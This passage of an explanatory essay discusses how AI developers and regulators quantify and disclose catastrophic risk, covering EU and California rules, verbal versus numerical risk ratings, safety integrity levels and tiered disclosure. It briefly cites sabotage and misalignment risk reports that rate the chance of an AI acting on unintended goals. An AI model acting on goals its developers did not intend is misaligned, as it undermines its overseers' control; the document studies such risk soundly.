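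Before releasing a model, the developer normally gives the EU's AI Office a report on the results. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. It must also describe foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's AI model will contribute to certain large harms. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, these include the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law defines how large the harm must be, but "foreseeable and material" could mean anything from a 1 in 10 chance to a 1 in 10,000 chance.

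Under California law, large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that developers can do this in system cards, the documents they already publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. According to the California Legislature's summary of the law, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

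### What do developers publish?

Developers mostly publish capability scores and qualitative descriptions. Touzet and colleagues found in late 2025 that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely measured only capabilities. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the thresholds in companies' safety policies as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

Anthropic also rates the overall level of risk, but it gives its headline ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned AI (AI that acts on goals its developers did not intend) "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published its first regular Risk Report in February 2026 and its second in August. A blog post on the second, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low".

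Outsiders can challenge a verbal rating if the developer explains it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that AI automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR could assess the argument without a probability, partly because Anthropic gave it unpublished material.

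A verbal rating such as "very low" can't be compared with a numerical limit. A change from "very low" to "low" might mean that the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. The UN's climate panel avoids this problem by defining its terms numerically. For example, "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. Developers could do the same, which might show that some of them use "very low" for larger risks than readers expect.

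"Catastrophic" also needs a definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and the company covers California's definition in separate documents. The NotPetya worm caused about ten times the damage threshold in California's definition but came nowhere near destabilising the world. An estimate of catastrophic risk could therefore be low under Anthropic's definition and high under California's.

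The numbers in the policy describe capabilities. For instance, a doubling in the speed of AI progress, with automation as a plausible cause, would be one sign that AI had automated research to a dangerous degree. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. The company has dropped that commitment, arguing that the total risk depends on every developer and that pausing alone could leave the least careful ones in the lead. It now recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe.

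### Who should set the limit?

If governments don't set limits, developers will set their own. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this has already led to weak standards, which developers present in the language of safety engineering. They criticise developers for promising to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a number. As an example of a proper standard, they cite safety integrity levels, which specify how often a safety function may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure in up to 10% of cases, and the highest in up to 0.01%. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests would be on the border between the lowest level and the next.

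A numerical limit can be a weak standard if it was set for a different kind of risk. Khlaaf and West cite a proposal by Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, that nuclear power should cause at most about 1 death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would exactly meet that limit, but the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%. Starr also considered societal risk, the chance of a single event that kills many people, and any limit for AI would have to cover both individual and societal risk.

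Khlaaf and West want technical experts to estimate the risk and democratic institutions to decide how much is acceptable. The SaferAI team has proposed a similar division of work: developers model the risk, independent experts audit the results, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance. But Khlaaf and West also argue that safety can be assessed only for a specific use, as regulators assess a particular aircraft design. On this view, a single probability for everything a general-purpose AI system might do would mean very little. SaferAI's scenarios partly address this objection because each specifies an attacker, a target and a method, but nobody can write a scenario for every use of such a system.

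A regulator that sets a limit should also decide in advance how developers must calculate the figure. Otherwise, a developer whose mean is above the limit could report the median or choose a curve with a thinner tail. Jackson and colleagues expect limits set in advance to require simpler models that others can repeat more easily. These models would leave out some detail but give developers fewer choices to adjust after seeing the result.

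### What should a risk report disclose?

A reader needs to know which choices produced the figure, and whether other reasonable choices would have changed the decision.

| What to disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of the questions | Whether experts estimated an average or the variation between cases |
| The meaning of the three numbers | Whether the ends are absolute limits or 5% and 95% points, and whether the middle number is a mode, median or mean |
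| The experts' results on questions with known answers | Whether their ranges should be wider |
| The fitted distributions | How much probability lies outside the values the experts gave |
| The assumed links between inputs | Whether many estimates could be wrong in the same direction |
| The treatment of extreme losses | Whether a cap or a thin tail makes disasters look impossible |
| The omitted scenarios and routes | Whether the total leaves out a large part of the risk |
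| The results under alternative choices | Whether the decision would change |

The last item is the most useful because it shows how much the others matter. An analyst could test all 16 combinations of two curves, two pooling rules, two levels of coverage and two assumptions about how the inputs are linked. If the mean is below the limit in all 16, readers do not have to agree on which choices are best. If the mean is below the limit in only nine, the developer should not claim to have met the limit.

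Some of this information could help attackers, especially which attack steps are easiest. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public sees the main findings and trusted technical bodies see the details. A developer could still publish all 16 results without revealing the success rate of any attack step. Participants also thought that an organisation should not audit a developer it has sold services to, and that legal protection would encourage developers to report dangers they had not yet fixed.

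Jackson and colleagues propose validating at least parts of a model through controlled experiments like the one with security testers described earlier. They also recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modellers are in it, so that modellers can see which estimates to revise when something changes.

The workshop participants generally wanted new evidence to trigger updates, not just a fixed schedule. Such evidence could include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or the failure of a central assumption. The EU code requires developers to update their reports after serious incidents or other changes that undermine their case for accepting the risk, and also usually at least every six months for their most capable models. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a reason to update any risk model based on the assumption that all attackers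 were human.
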